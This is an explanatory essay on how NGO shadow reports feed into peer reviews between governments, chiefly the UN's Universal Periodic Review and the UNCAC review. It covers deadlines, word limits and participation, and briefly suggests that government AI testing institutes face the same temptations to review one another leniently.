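# Civil society shadow reports in reviews of governments by other governments, and their possible use for AI institutes

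## What a shadow report is and why governments' reviews of each other need one

A shadow report is a nongovernmental organisation's (NGO's) account of a government's record, offered alongside the government's own account when an international body reviews that record. In an early example, Japan's government sent its first report to the UN Human Rights Committee in 1980. The committee, a panel of independent experts that monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, found the report vague and general. In 1987, forty days before the government submitted its second report, twelve Japanese NGOs obtained copies and published counter-reports that could be compared with the official text. Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, uses the episode to illustrate how human rights treaty bodies generally depend on NGOs. Governments have reason to cover up their own abuses, and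 most of these bodies do little more than collect what governments send them, so NGOs supply nearly all of the independent information.

NGOs mostly call these reports "shadow reports", the UN's official term is "alternative report", and anti-corruption groups prefer "parallel report". *The Human Rights Alternative Reporting Cycle* (de Vries and Droesen, 2015), a manual for activists, uses the first two terms interchangeably. NGOs' own reports are still useful when a government consults NGOs before writing its report. According to the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), South Africa consulted civil society on its first report to the UN committee on economic, social and cultural rights, and said it had worked the comments into the final draft. Three NGOs still sent the committee a joint report in 2018 on the situation of people who defend those rights, including some in the mining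 sector. Their report contributed to a separate paragraph in the committee's findings, with three recommendations.

### Governments as examiners

Japan and South Africa answered to committees of independent experts, but in a peer review the examiners are other governments. Pagani, in *Peer Review*, a 2002 paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defined the practice as the "systematic examination and assessment" of a state's performance by other states, meant to help it improve its policy, adopt good practice and meet established standards. The review ends in recommendations that no court enforces. The state chooses whether to carry them out, and any pressure to do so comes from the opinion of its counterparts. Pagani called this peer pressure.

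The broadest review of governments by other governments is the Universal Periodic Review (UPR). The UN General Assembly created it in 2006 along with the Human Rights Council, after the Council's predecessor had lost credibility by choosing its targets selectively. Every UN member state is reviewed about once every five years, and any other member may make recommendations to it. States are reviewed against the UN Charter, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the human rights treaties they have joined, their voluntary pledges, and the recommendations they accepted last time (Shah and Sivakumaran, *The Use of International Human Rights Law in the Universal Periodic Review*). NGOs reach the reviewing states mainly through the stakeholder summary, a short document in which the UN human rights office condenses their submissions. Participation is close to universal, but Lane (2026) documents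 several occasions on which a state refused to cooperate or withdrew.

The review under the UN Convention against Corruption (UNCAC), from here on the corruption convention review, is less public. The convention had 187 parties in 2020. Experts from two of them examine a third, and staff of the UN Office on Drugs and Crime serve as the secretariat. The first round dealt with criminal law and international cooperation, and the second deals with prevention and the recovery of stolen assets. The rules forbid ranking countries. Carraro and Jongen (2020) note in *Peer Review in Financial Integrity Matters*, a background paper for a UN panel, that the parties never discuss an individual country's report in plenary. A government outside the reviewing pair can't make recommendations or find out from the review itself how the country did.

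### The five stages

Carraro and Jongen divide a typical peer review into five stages, beginning with the collection of information. The state under review fills in a questionnaire about itself, which under the UN Convention against Corruption (UNCAC) is the self-assessment checklist. The secretariat, other states and outside groups may add information, and often a team visits the country. Reviews differ considerably in how they involve outside groups. Under the Inter-American Convention against Corruption, NGOs answer the same questionnaire as the government, while under UNCAC the state under review decides which outside groups, if any, can contribute.

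Evaluation comes next. In the UPR, all member states can take part, and diplomats usually do the work in coordination with their ministries at home. In the corruption convention review, specialists from the two reviewing countries do the evaluation. The OECD's Working Group on Bribery, which polices a treaty against bribing foreign officials, combines these methods by having two countries lead the evaluation and the whole group then review their report.

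The reviewers and the government under review pass the draft report back and forth before it is adopted. In the OECD group, every member present except the state under review must agree to the text, a rule known as consensus minus one. In the corruption convention review, that state has a say over the final wording.

Publication is the fourth stage. The UN webcasts the UPR's sessions. For the corruption convention review, it publishes an executive summary and lets the state decide whether to release the full report. By 2020, more than half of the states had agreed to do so.

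The last stage is follow-up, which checks whether the state has acted. The OECD group can make a country repeat an evaluation if it has made too little progress. The corruption convention review had no follow-up system in 2020. It relied on states to report voluntarily, and by September 2019, 145 of 169 had given some information on their progress, in forms ranging from diplomatic notes to statements at meetings. Carraro and Jongen found no follow-up system in the UPR either, although accepted recommendations come up again at the next review.

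### Why reviewing states go easy

Reviewing states know that they will be reviewed in turn. Dai points out that, in monitoring generally, a government that votes for scrutiny of others also votes for scrutiny of itself, and it may fear being scrutinized more than it values scrutinizing others. In human rights there is little to offset that fear, because the victims are usually the offending state's own citizens. If a state holds a prisoner without trial, for example, a foreign government seldom has anything at stake. When a country breaks trade rules, by contrast, exporters abroad lose money and complain to their own governments, which then have an interest in taking up the case.

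Alliances also affect which issues states raise. *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime* (2021) uses UPR data to show that states tend to criticise adversaries on sensitive issues, those that touch a regime's power and legitimacy, and to raise safer topics with friends. An ally can therefore make a fair number of recommendations and still leave out the worst problems. In Carraro and Jongen's research, an overwhelming majority of the review participants who responded said that power imbalances get some countries milder treatment in the UPR than their human rights situation seems to warrant. Several described states bargaining over the final report to make it more positive than the review had been. These accounts are perceptions and don't measure leniency, but they fit the voting-booth logic that Dai describes.

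Reviewers sometimes hold back for reasons unrelated to politics. They are short of time, and as foreigners they have limited knowledge of the country. The Australian Treasury's *Peer review in the context of regional integration* (2019), which covers economic reviews, treats cases in which reviewers know more than the country's own authorities as exceptions. Carraro and Jongen cite figures from an international review of tax practices in which 127 members could in principle comment on one another. In the 2017 report, none of the 44 countries under review had received comments from more than ten members.

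### Ignorance, silence and inaction

A review can fail through ignorance, when the reviewers do not know of a problem; silence, when they know of it but do not say so; or inaction, when they say so but nothing is done.

A shadow report can directly fix only reviewers' lack of information. If a state's own account leaves out a pattern of police beatings, and nobody in the reviewing delegation follows that country closely, the delegation can learn about the beatings from a dated, documented description. This helps whether the state hid the information or was too stretched to provide it. When Nepal was preparing for its UPR in 2015, for example, the responsible section of its ministry was also reporting to three UN treaty bodies and had reached the limit of its capacity.

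A delegation that already knows about the beatings and keeps quiet to protect an alliance learns nothing from another report of them. But an NGO can make it harder to keep quiet by publishing the facts, so that other delegations, journalists and the reviewing state's own voters can see what the delegation left out. This works only if outsiders can see what was said in the review. Anyone can watch a UPR session and note who raised what. In the corruption convention review, the two teams of experts can drop a point during drafting and the full report can stay unpublished, so outsiders may never know that the point came up.

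A shadow report can do least about a government's failure to act, because the recommendations aren't binding. An NGO can publicise the gap between what a government accepted and what it did, and can report on it again at the next review. This again works by making it harder to stay silent, this time for the state under review. Carraro and Jongen note that the corruption convention review often asks states to "consider" a measure, and no clear standard exists for whether a state has considered it enough. If an NGO proposes a specific step and gets a reviewing state to recommend it, people can at least check whether the government took that step.

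### Inspection and complaint

Political scientists call this use of outsiders fire-alarm oversight. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished it from police-patrol oversight as a way for the US Congress to keep control of government agencies. In police-patrol oversight, Congress looks for trouble itself. In fire-alarm oversight, it makes rules that let citizens and interest groups do the looking and complain when they find something. Magazinnik's MIT course, *Introduction to the American Political Process*, lists reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings as tools for patrols, and access to information and the right to challenge an agency in court as tools for alarms. On this theory, legislators prefer alarms because interest groups do the work of searching and legislators get the credit for fixing something that constituents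 care about.

Raustiala (2004), in *Police Patrols & Fire Alarms in the NAAEC*, applied the idea to treaties. The NAAEC was the environmental side agreement to the North American Free Trade Agreement, and it let any resident of Canada, Mexico or the United States allege that one of the three governments was failing to enforce its own environmental law. If the complaint passed the secretariat's scrutiny, the government had to respond. Raustiala's case for the arrangement is that residents already have much of the relevant information. People who fish a river, for example, regularly see the state of the water, whereas an inspector has to travel there and may find nothing. But the distinction between patrols and alarms concerns only how information arrives, and Raustiala explicitly treats what anyone does with it afterwards as a separate matter.

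In this scheme, a peer review is a patrol, though governments carry it out reluctantly, and a shadow report adds an alarm. One advantage over a pure complaints system is that reviews happen on a schedule, so an NGO only has to persuade reviewers to look at a particular issue, rather than persuade someone to open an inquiry.

Shadow reports share the main weakness of alarms, which is that they bring in the grievances only of those who are able to complain. For some people complaining is dangerous. In 2016 Burundian human rights defenders and international NGOs sent a joint report to the UN Committee against Torture, another expert body. After the first day of the review, the government's delegation said it had not had time to study the allegations, and it stayed away from the rest. ISHR records that the Human Rights Council later condemned this, together with a "retaliatory threat to disbar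 Burundian lawyers participating in the review". Dai explains that such threats work because the person who speaks out bears the burden while everyone else shares the benefit, so each victim has a reason to wait for another to go first.

Other victims cannot complain because they do not know they have been harmed, or by whom. Dai asks of any violation whether the people it harms can feel the effect and whether they can tell who caused it. A torture victim usually can do both. But people do not feel the ozone layer thinning, and fishermen with empty nets may not know whose fleet took the fish. Much corruption is probably similar. Someone who has to bribe a clerk knows it, but taxpayers who overpay for a road after a rigged tender generally do not. An NGO has to discover such violations itself before it can report them. Raustiala thinks alarms are unlikely to work at all where only a few insiders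 hold the evidence and can hide it, as with a secret chemical weapons programme.

The number of complaints is therefore a poor guide to the size of a problem. Complaints under the North American agreement were more than 1,400 per cent higher per head of population against Canada than against the United States. Raustiala thinks the most likely explanation is that Americans had better remedies in their own courts and did not need the procedure, rather than that Canada enforced its laws so much worse.

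Those who do complain have interests of their own. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) compares an agency's clients to students, who complain to the professor when a mark is too low but never when it is too high. It also describes a "boy who cried wolf" problem from research on American courts, in which a higher court stops listening to a judge who dissents over every marginal lapse. A reviewing state has to ask who wrote a shadow report and what that group would never have reported.

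AI institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. The question now arises for them because their natural reviewers are one another, and they would have many of the same reasons to go easy on each other. Complaints also work worst for failures that hardly any victim would feel and few outsiders could see, such as a test that an institute botched or whose result it played down.

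## Getting a report into the Universal Periodic Review

NGOs can't make recommendations in the UPR, and they can't speak while states are making theirs. To get a problem into the review, an NGO sends a report to the UN human rights office months ahead and then tries to persuade at least one government to raise it. Both steps have tight word and time limits, which largely determine what a useful report looks like.

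Reviewing states start from three documents. The government under review writes a national report of up to 10,700 words. The UN human rights office prepares the other two, each up to 5,350 words, or about ten pages. One is a compilation of what UN bodies, such as the committees that monitor human rights treaties, have found about the country. The other is the stakeholder summary, which draws on submissions from NGOs, regional organisations and national human rights institutions (public watchdogs set up by the state). These limits come from *Universal Periodic Review*, a set of training slides based on the office's guidelines for the fourth cycle of reviews (2022 to 2027).

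Contributors to the summary do not have to be NGOs. Guidelines from an earlier cycle also listed human rights defenders, universities and research institutes (UN human rights office, OHCHR, 2015). Contributors do not need the UN accreditation that NGOs must have to speak at the end of the process.

### An early deadline

The office asks for submissions about six months before the review. For Australia's review in January and February 2026, NGOs had to file by 25 June 2025. The closing plenary was due in July 2026, more than a year after that deadline, according to Humanists International's *Relevant UPR Deadlines for Member Organizations* (2023). ILGA's *UN Treaty Bodies deadlines* gives a filing date of 12 March for Eswatini, whose review fell in the October–November 2026 session.

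The government's own report is due only ten weeks before the review, so an NGO usually has to write its report before the government has finished. The Japanese NGOs of 1987, by contrast, had the official text when they wrote their counter-reports. An NGO in the UPR does have the list of recommendations that the government accepted last time, which is a better starting point. *Universal Periodic Review*, a guide to the fourth cycle by the Geneva NGO UPR Info and the UN office's UPR branch, asks contributors to report on what became of those recommendations and on what has happened since.

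Contributors open an account, which the office can take a day to approve, and then upload their submission as a Word file through an online system. They may attach up to ten annexes. Neither annexes nor endnotes count towards the word limit, but the office ignores any substantive content in endnotes. It rejects petitions and complaints about one person's situation, and accepts individual cases only exceptionally, for example where they illustrate a common practice. It also excludes any submission that would identify a child or a victim of sexual violence. It publishes all other submissions online under the contributor's name, with no option of confidentiality, which can put contributors at risk where governments punish people for talking to the UN.

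Newcomers do manage to submit reports. In January 2026 UPR Info followed up on people it had trained and found that 82 per cent had gone on to submit a report, 61 per cent of them for the first time. People who sign up for such training presumably already intend to submit one.

### Ten pages for everyone

A single organisation may submit up to 2,815 words and a coalition up to 5,630, the same limits given in guides to earlier cycles. A full-length coalition report is therefore longer than the entire summary.

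How much of each report survives depends on how many groups submit one. A study of the first two cycles, described below, drew on reports from more than 7,000 organisations or coalitions across about 385 reviews, or about 18 per review. The table assumes that half of the submissions come from single organisations and half from coalitions, and that all use their full allowance.

| Submissions | Words allowed in total | Share that fits in the summary | Summary words per submission |
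| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 8,445 | 63% | 2,675 |
| 18 | 76,005 | 7% | 297 |
| 60 | 253,350 | 2% | 89 |

Many submissions are shorter than the limit, so the true share is somewhat higher. But national institutions and regional bodies also take up part of the summary. An NGO can expect the equivalent of roughly half a page in an average country, and a few sentences in one that attracts a lot of attention.

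### What the UN office keeps

The office does not divide the space in its summaries evenly. A 2022 study in the *Review of International Organizations* examined who got space in the reviews from 2008 to 2016. The summaries generally credit each point to the organisations that made it, so the author could trace sentences to their sources. A program searched every sentence for contributors' names and counted its characters, leaving out spaces, punctuation and the names themselves. If a sentence named no contributor, the author checked its endnote. If the endnote didn't name one either, the author credited the sentence to whoever the previous sentence had named.

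The author then tested which factors were associated with getting more space. She or he measured reputation by consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), the UN's formal accreditation for NGOs. Tone was scored with software that rates the emotional charge of words, after machine translation of the reports that weren't in English. The author also counted the organisations behind each report.

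The office was more likely to take up information if it came from reputable organisations, used neutral language, or was backed by more organisations. NGOs with general or special status, the upper two of the three accreditation grades, were treated better than NGOs with no status, but those on the lowest grade, the roster, were not. It is unclear whether a report lost space when more groups wrote about the same country, because the answer changed with the statistical model.

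These are correlations, and the one for reputation is the hardest to interpret, because accredited NGOs may have staff who have written many such reports and know what the office can use. The measure of tone is crude, since this kind of software can score an exact account of torture as negative however flatly the NGO writes it. Counting characters measures space rather than importance, so a long sentence about a minor law counts for more than a short one about killings. Still, the pattern is what one would expect from officials who must quickly condense thousands of words about a UN member state into a document that the state will read. A group drafting a report can choose its tone and partners, though it can't change its accreditation by the deadline.

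### Finding a government to speak

The summary appears online between ten and six weeks before the review. Delegations have dozens of other countries to prepare for, so groups can't count on them to find the right paragraph. In their guide, UPR Info and the UN office suggest meeting embassies in the country under review, or the permanent missions (governments' offices to the UN) in Geneva, and giving them proposed recommendations along with the report.

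UPR Info also runs briefings called pre-sessions, where a panel of NGOs speaks to the Geneva missions. According to the *Application Form* for the November 2026 reviews, NGOs had to apply by 10 May, and successful applicants had to take three online trainings and attend a seminar in Geneva on 24 August. Not everyone who applies gets a place. The meetings are public and the state under review is also invited, so if an NGO doesn't want its own government to hear something, it has to say it privately at an embassy.

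### Three and a half hours

The review lasts 210 minutes. The government has 70 of them to present its report and answer questions, and the other states share the remaining 140. Members of the Human Rights Council may speak for three minutes each and other states for two. The Council has 47 members, so if every member took its full three minutes, non-members would have no time to speak.

Lane and Storey report in *Achieving Universality* that 88 states made 279 recommendations at Nicaragua's review in November 2024, an average of just over three each. Dividing the 140 minutes equally would have given each state about 95 seconds. A delegation choosing about three points for a whole country can't use most of an NGO's list of twenty.

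States can also send written questions beforehand. The UN publishes them, but the government under review decides whether to answer. NGOs may attend the session or watch it online. Three states drawn by lot, known as the troika, prepare the session report with help from the secretariat and the government under review, and they reproduce the recommendations word for word. A vague recommendation therefore stays in the record as worded for the next four and a half years, unless the state that made it asks for a change when the session report comes up for adoption.

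The government must then answer each recommendation by either supporting it or noting it. There is no option labelled "reject", but noting a recommendation generally amounts to rejecting it. Some governments justify noting a recommendation by saying it infringes their sovereignty. The written answer, called the addendum, is due two weeks before the Council's plenary and may run to 2,675 words. For a country with 279 recommendations, that is fewer than ten words each, which leaves little room for explanation. The months between the session and the addendum are a good time for NGOs to lobby the government at home, especially on recommendations it hasn't yet taken a position on.

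### The plenary and the mid-term report

NGOs first get to speak when the Council adopts the outcome in plenary, several months after the review. The Council spends an hour on each country: 20 minutes for the government, 20 for other states, two for the country's national human rights institution and 18 for NGOs. That allows twelve NGO speakers at the usual 90 seconds each. NGOs need ECOSOC accreditation to speak, but they can send a recorded video instead of travelling to Geneva.

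By then the recommendations are fixed, and much of the hour tends to be wasted. UPR Info's *Strengthening the Universal Periodic Review* (2026) complains that governments repeat positions already set out in their addendum, while other states mostly welcome the outcome. It calls for governments to present priorities and timelines for carrying out the recommendations they have accepted. An accredited NGO can use its 90 seconds to ask which ministry is responsible for a recommendation and when it will be carried out.

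About two years after the review, NGOs can send the UN office a mid-term report on what the government has done so far. The office posts these reports online and sets no format, word limit or deadline. Unlike the original submission, a mid-term report doesn't have to fit into a summary. But no review session follows it, so the NGO has to find its own audience in parliament, the press or the embassies of the governments that made the recommendations.

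### Drafting for the limits

The average allotment of about 300 words is enough for two or three problems, each with a finding, some evidence and a proposed remedy. If an NGO raises ten, an official in Geneva will choose among them. The NGO does better to choose two or three itself and put the rest in an annex for embassies that ask.

Coalitions get twice as many words as single organisations, and the 2022 study suggests that the UN office gives more space to reports with more backers. A delegation can also cite a broad coalition without seeming to take up one group's cause. But joint reports are slow to draft, and every member has to accept the text, which may mean dropping the sharpest point. Well-known organisations often write alone, because they can count on a place in the summary. Smaller groups can do both, since an organisation may file one report of its own, lead one coalition and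 join any number of others. A group that works on a single prison, for example, could put its evidence in its own report and its main demand in a coalition's.

The report's tone should be flat, for the reasons given in the study and because a diplomat may have to read the words aloud. Specific figures and dates, and a short account of how the NGO gathered them, make it more credible than adjectives do.

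UPR Info and the UN office advise contributors to make each proposed recommendation specific, measurable, achievable, result-oriented and time-bound. A deadline for recording all police interviews on video is easier to check later than a call to "strengthen efforts" against abuse. But more precise wording also gives the government a clearer reason to note the recommendation instead of supporting it, so an NGO might offer delegations two versions, one with a date and one without.

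The best delegation for an NGO to approach depends on the issue. States press their adversaries harder on sensitive subjects, so a rival government is the easiest to recruit for a report on torture, but its criticism is also the easiest to dismiss as hostility. A friendly government is harder to persuade, but its recommendation is probably worth more. The NGO can search UPR Info's database of past recommendations for states that have raised similar problems in other countries. A donor that already funds police reform in the country is also a good candidate, since it could offer to pay for what it recommends.

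An NGO's proposal can change a lot before it becomes a recommendation. Suppose an NGO interviews 60 people who have been in police custody, and 22 describe beatings during questioning. Its report gives those figures, names the four cities involved, notes that the government accepted a recommendation on ill-treatment at its last review, and proposes video recording of all police interviews by 2029. In the stakeholder summary, this becomes one sentence saying that the NGO reports beatings in custody and recommends recording interviews, without the figures or the date. The NGO then meets an embassy and hands over a single page that includes both. The embassy likes the idea, but its ministry at home prefers not to set another country a deadline, so its diplomat in Geneva recommends introducing video recording of police interviews without giving a date. The government under review supports this.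 Two years later the NGO can report how many stations have cameras, but it can no longer hold the government to 2029. If the embassy had turned the NGO down, the proposal might well have got no further than the summary.

### Governments that stay away

All of this depends on the government taking part. The UN human rights office still advertises 100 per cent participation, but Lane and Storey show why that figure makes the process look better than it is. What an NGO loses depends on the stage at which the government drops out.

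Cabo Verde in 2008 and Comoros in 2009 did not submit national reports. Cabo Verde, at least, lacked the capacity to write one. Both attended their reviews, so states could still make recommendations. Israel boycotted its session in January 2013 but, after months of diplomacy, attended a rescheduled one that October. In 2018 it did not attend the plenary where the Council adopted the outcome of its review. It had already sent its responses to the recommendations, supporting 70 and noting 170.

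Nicaragua left at a more damaging point. It took part in its 2024 review by recorded video, announced in February 2025 that it was withdrawing from the Council, and never answered the 279 recommendations it had received. The Council has postponed adopting the review's outcome three times, according to a joint NGO statement, ISHR's *Human Rights Council must urgently address persistent non-cooperation with the UPR* (2026). Nicaraguan groups have a public list of what other governments asked for, but no commitment from their own government that they can hold it to.

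The UN human rights office isn't accepting submissions on Myanmar for the fourth cycle, because the UN General Assembly has still not decided who represents the country. Myanmar had its third review in January 2021, days before a military coup, and the Council cannot finish that review or schedule the next until the question is settled. Ukraine's review has only been delayed. Its government is willing to take part but asked for more time because of the war, and the review is now scheduled for January 2027.

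The United States is the first country to refuse an entire review. It gave notice in August 2025, sent no national report and did not attend that November. The Council moved the review to 10 November 2026, and the US did not attend then either. CBS News' *U.S. set to become first nation to refuse a U.N. Human Rights* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had already pulled out of the Council, accusing it of bias against the US and Israel and of failing to uphold its own values.

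American NGOs had filed reports in 2025, and for its briefing on the US, UPR Info considered only groups that had since updated theirs. But without a dialogue, no government can turn a report into a recommendation. Some organisations held a "People's UPR" in New York instead, and in May 2026 Dávila and Bartlett published *People's UPR Report Submissions*, a collection that law school clinics had compiled. Lane and Storey doubt that such events can replace scrutiny by other states, but the events do at least keep the evidence together in case the US government returns to the review.

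Accounts differ on what the Council did next. Xinhua's *U.S. skips UN human rights review for second time* (2026) says the Council postponed the review itself until January 2027. EconoTimes' *U.S. Skips U.N. Human Rights Review for Second Straight Year* (2026), which draws on reporting by NPR, says it postponed only the discussion of how to respond. Under the rules, the Council will address "persistent non-cooperation" as appropriate once it has exhausted all efforts to bring a state back, but no penalty is specified.

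NGOs disagree about how to respond when a state skips its review. ISHR's *US skipping mandatory review requires immediate response from UN Human Rights Council* (2026) calls for closer scrutiny of the country, and Human Rights Watch's *US Failure to Undergo UN Rights Review Should Not be Tolerated* (2026) likewise asks for consequences. UPR Info opposes holding a review without the government because it sees the UPR as a dialogue, which would become one-sided. It would instead bar the state from taking part in other countries' reviews, while still letting NGOs submit reports on it. That penalty might deter a government that values its say in those reviews, but it would have little effect on one that has already left the process. For NGOs in such a country, a review in the government's absence would at least produce recommendations, though the government would not respond to them, as happened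 with Nicaragua.

### Budget cuts and the next cycle

The UN's money problems also threaten the process. In December 2025 the UN's Deputy High Commissioner for Human Rights, Al-Nashif (2025), warned in *Organizational session for the 20th cycle of the Human Rights Council* that funding and staffing for 2026 would "drastically limit" the secretariat's ability to deliver reviews on schedule. The UPR still held a session that November, but ISHR's *UN financial crisis* reports that the office behind it had 117 posts cut in the 2026 budget and about $25 million less in approved funds than the year before. By early February the office had received only a fifth of its money for the year. The Council has also shortened its sessions by at least a tenth.

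Shadow reports may matter more as a result. The UN compilation, one of the three background documents, relies heavily on the expert committees that monitor treaties, and cuts to their meeting time delayed 39 country reviews in 2025. If a committee hasn't examined a country for years, recent information in the background documents has to come from the government or from NGOs. But the staff who read and condense the NGOs' reports work in the same shrinking office.

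UPR Info's calendar lists reviews in January 2027 and then none until November. The Council must decide by its 64th session, due in early 2027, when the fifth cycle will start, and it is consulting on changes to the process in the meantime. One proposal would let states submit recommendations in writing before the session. UPR Info supports this, provided a recommendation counts only if the state also speaks in the review. It would also like an online platform where governments could see each other's proposed recommendations, back similar ones and offer money or expertise to carry them out. Early submission would leave NGOs less time to persuade a delegation after the summary is published, because they would have to do so before the delegation files its recommendations.

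## Getting a report into a review under the UN Convention against Corruption

The corruption convention review gives NGOs no guaranteed way to get a submission into the file, unlike the Universal Periodic Review (UPR), where anyone who follows the UN human rights office's rules can do so. An NGO can write a parallel report, but nobody in the review has to read it, and the government under review decides at almost every step whether outsiders take part.

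The convention's parties adopted terms of reference for the review in Doha in November 2009. UNODC (2009) published them with draft guidelines for the expert reviewers. Under the terms, the review is "non-adversarial and non-punitive". It is also supposed to be transparent and inclusive, as NGOs often point out, but the detailed provisions leave most of that to each government.

Most of what outsiders know about how governments use this freedom comes from the Global Civil Society Coalition for the UNCAC, a network of NGOs still widely known as the UNCAC Coalition. It asks governments how their reviews are going and supports groups that write parallel reports. It also campaigns for more NGO access, so it has a stake in its judgements of good and bad practice. Its counts of published documents are easier to trust, because anyone can check them on UNODC's country pages.

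### Two reviewers and one official

Two other parties to the convention, chosen by lot, review each state. One must come from the same region and, if possible, have a similar legal system. Two states may not review each other, which rules out the most direct way to trade leniency, but each party still both carries out one to three reviews per cycle and is reviewed itself. A government can ask for a new draw, normally no more than twice.

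Only two governments matter in a UNCAC review, and an NGO has no say in which, whereas in the UPR it can look for a sympathetic government among more than 190. Ukraine drew Latvia and Paraguay for its current review, according to *UNCAC implementation and review*, a page by its anti-corruption agency, the NACP. Even excellent contacts at the German embassy, for example, would therefore be of little use to a Ukrainian group.

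The state under review also appoints a focal point, an official who coordinates its side of the process. An NGO needs to find this person first, since the focal point knows the timetable and usually has some influence over who is invited. Governments don't have to publish the name. The UNCAC Coalition's *UNCAC Review Status Tracker*, an online table covering every party, gives the focal point's name and post where the coalition has found them. Where it hasn't, the coalition suggests looking through the list of government experts on UNODC's page for the country. Each party names up to 15 of these experts, and the list can also help an NGO work out whom to contact in the two reviewing states.

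### The self-assessment checklist

The review starts with the checklist. Under the terms of reference, the government "shall endeavour" to prepare its answers through broad consultations, including with groups outside the public sector. This only requires the government to try, and it faces no penalty if it consults nobody.

Some governments consult civil society. Togo and Nigeria held workshops, and the UK, Switzerland and Germany shared a draft for comment, according to the UNCAC Coalition's *Meaningful, transparent and inclusive UNCAC implementation reviews* (2025). British NGOs in the Bond Anti-Corruption Group also wrote their own joint response to the checklist. The government published it, and the group presented its findings to the reviewers in person. No parallel report has come much closer to official standing in the process.

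Getting a point into the checklist is worthwhile because the reviewers work mainly from it. They begin with a desk review of the answers and any further material the government supplies. UNODC's guidelines ask them to make their own analysis of "the facts provided by the State party under review". They may also use information from international organisations and from other anti-corruption reviews to which the state belongs, but NGOs are not among the listed sources.

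This leaves an indirect route through other official reviews. If an NGO persuades the OECD's Working Group on Bribery to adopt a finding about its country, the convention's reviewers can then receive it as the work of an official body. This may soon become easier, because Ukraine has proposed letting governments cite reports from other reviews in the next version of the checklist instead of repeating the information, according to the UNCAC Coalition's *Key Recommendations for a User-friendly, Comprehensive Self-Assessment Checklist* (2026). However, only some countries take part in another review, and that review may not have covered the NGO's subject.

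### The country visit

The reviewers travel to the country only if its government agrees, and the government organises the visit. It can instead choose a joint meeting in Vienna or limit the exchange to calls and emails. If there is a visit, the terms of reference encourage the government to let the reviewers meet "all relevant national stakeholders".

Visits by reviewers are now common, and stakeholders from outside government have taken part in most of the direct meetings between reviewers and governments. But "stakeholders" includes companies and universities, and the UNCAC Coalition points out that having stakeholders present doesn't mean independent groups attended. Some governments invited only a few friendly organisations, or kept their own officials in the room while NGOs spoke.

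Arrangements for meetings between NGOs and reviewers vary widely. Switzerland gave NGOs three months' notice, while Bulgaria, Portugal and Zimbabwe gave one month. Mongolia set aside three hours for the meeting, Bosnia and Herzegovina a whole day and Nigeria three days. Portugal gave each organisation an hour. Albania's focal point asked the coalition whom to invite. Austria, Namibia and several other countries let NGOs meet the reviewers without the government present.

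Even when a government invites many kinds of groups, few may come. Denmark invited NGOs, academics, journalists and businesses to its visit, but only Transparency International Denmark and a finance industry association attended, according to the UNCAC Coalition's *UNCAC at a glance, three years later* (2025). The subject is technical, and a group that works on corruption in hospitals may never have heard of the review. The coalition briefed groups in Denmark, New Zealand and Rwanda before the 2025 visits to those countries so that the groups could agree on their main messages.

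A group preparing for such a meeting should ask the focal point for the draft checklist, time with no officials present, and permission to hand over a written report. It also helps to tie every point to an article of the convention and to the government's answer on that article. Under the guidelines, the reviewing experts should ask only questions that relate to the review and add to what the government has already supplied, so a general account of how corrupt the country is will be of little use to them.

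### A report the government has to approve

After the visit, the experts write up their analysis and the secretariat turns it into a draft. The government under review then comments on the draft, and its comments go back to the experts. If the two sides disagree, they keep talking until they agree on a text.

The finished report runs to between 80 and 300 pages, and its executive summary to between seven and twelve, according to the UNCAC Coalition's introduction to the process, *Implementation Review Mechanism (IRM)*. Only the summary must be made public, and UNODC publishes it in all six UN languages. The government has to approve the summary as well as the full report, so neither contains anything it refused to accept.

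The reviewers and the secretariat must keep everything they learn in the process confidential, so an NGO that meets them may never find out whether they ignored its evidence or accepted it but lost the argument over the wording.

Even the full reports tend to concentrate on what the law provides. Transparency International, the anti-corruption NGO, analysed how more than a hundred of them treated Article 13 of the convention, which covers society's participation in fighting corruption. According to the UNCAC Coalition's *Shaping the Next Phase of the UNCAC Review Mechanism* (2026), Transparency International found that the reports often covered legal provisions at length but paid too little attention to whether NGOs could actually operate. This isn't surprising, since foreign experts can read a statute from their desks but depend on government data to assess enforcement, and in the first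 phase those data were often incomplete or missing.

The two kinds of report can treat the same subject very differently, as an invented example shows. A country has passed one law to protect officials who report corruption and another that makes members of parliament declare their assets. The executive summary lists both laws as progress and recommends that the government consider extending the first to private companies. Meanwhile, a local NGO asks five ministries how many reports of corruption they have received. Two say they have received nine between them, and three don't answer. The NGO interviews four people who reported corruption and learns that two lost their jobs. It also looks up 50 members' asset declarations and can't find 18 of them. The executive summary is accurate, but someone who read only that would think the main problem was that the first law didn't cover private companies.

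### Six months in theory, five years in practice

Under the terms of reference, a review should ideally take no longer than six months. None of the reviews completed in the current cycle met that target, and they took 5.3 years on average. The reviews of Liechtenstein, Malaysia and South Africa were the quickest, at between a year and eighteen months, while those of Bolivia and Honduras took nine years. Since the average covers only completed reviews, it will probably rise as the slower ones finish.

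The UNCAC Coalition published a count of all 192 parties on 21 November 2025, and the UNCAC Coalition updated it on 9 December.

| | 21 November 2025 | 9 December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews completed | 77 | 83 |
| Under way, before the country visit | 25 | 25 |
| Under way, after the country visit | 77 | 71 |
| Status unknown | 13 | 13 |
| Checklists published, completed reviews | 13 (17%) | 14 (17%) |
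| Full reports published, completed reviews | 48 (62%) | 49 (59%) |

About three-quarters of the unfinished reviews were past the visit. This suggests that much of the delay arises while states are writing and agreeing on the report, when outsiders have the least access. The 2009 draft guidelines may contribute to the delay because they give the experts two weeks to comment on each draft but set no deadline for the government under review.

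The parties extended the cycle to June 2026, hoping to complete at least 70 per cent of reviews, or about 134, by then. By December 2025 they had completed 43 per cent. Ukraine's anti-corruption agency was still finalising part of its checklist in May 2026, and in November the UNCAC Coalition noted in its tracker that several states would not finish until 2027.

Some governments have also told the coalition that they are reluctant to publish their checklist and full report because delays have left the documents outdated. Parallel reports can have the same problem. If a group finishes its research in time for a visit and the official report comes out four years later, the group's figures will be out of date when journalists might want them. A two-page update at that point is probably more useful than a longer report at the start.

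### The Transparency Pledge

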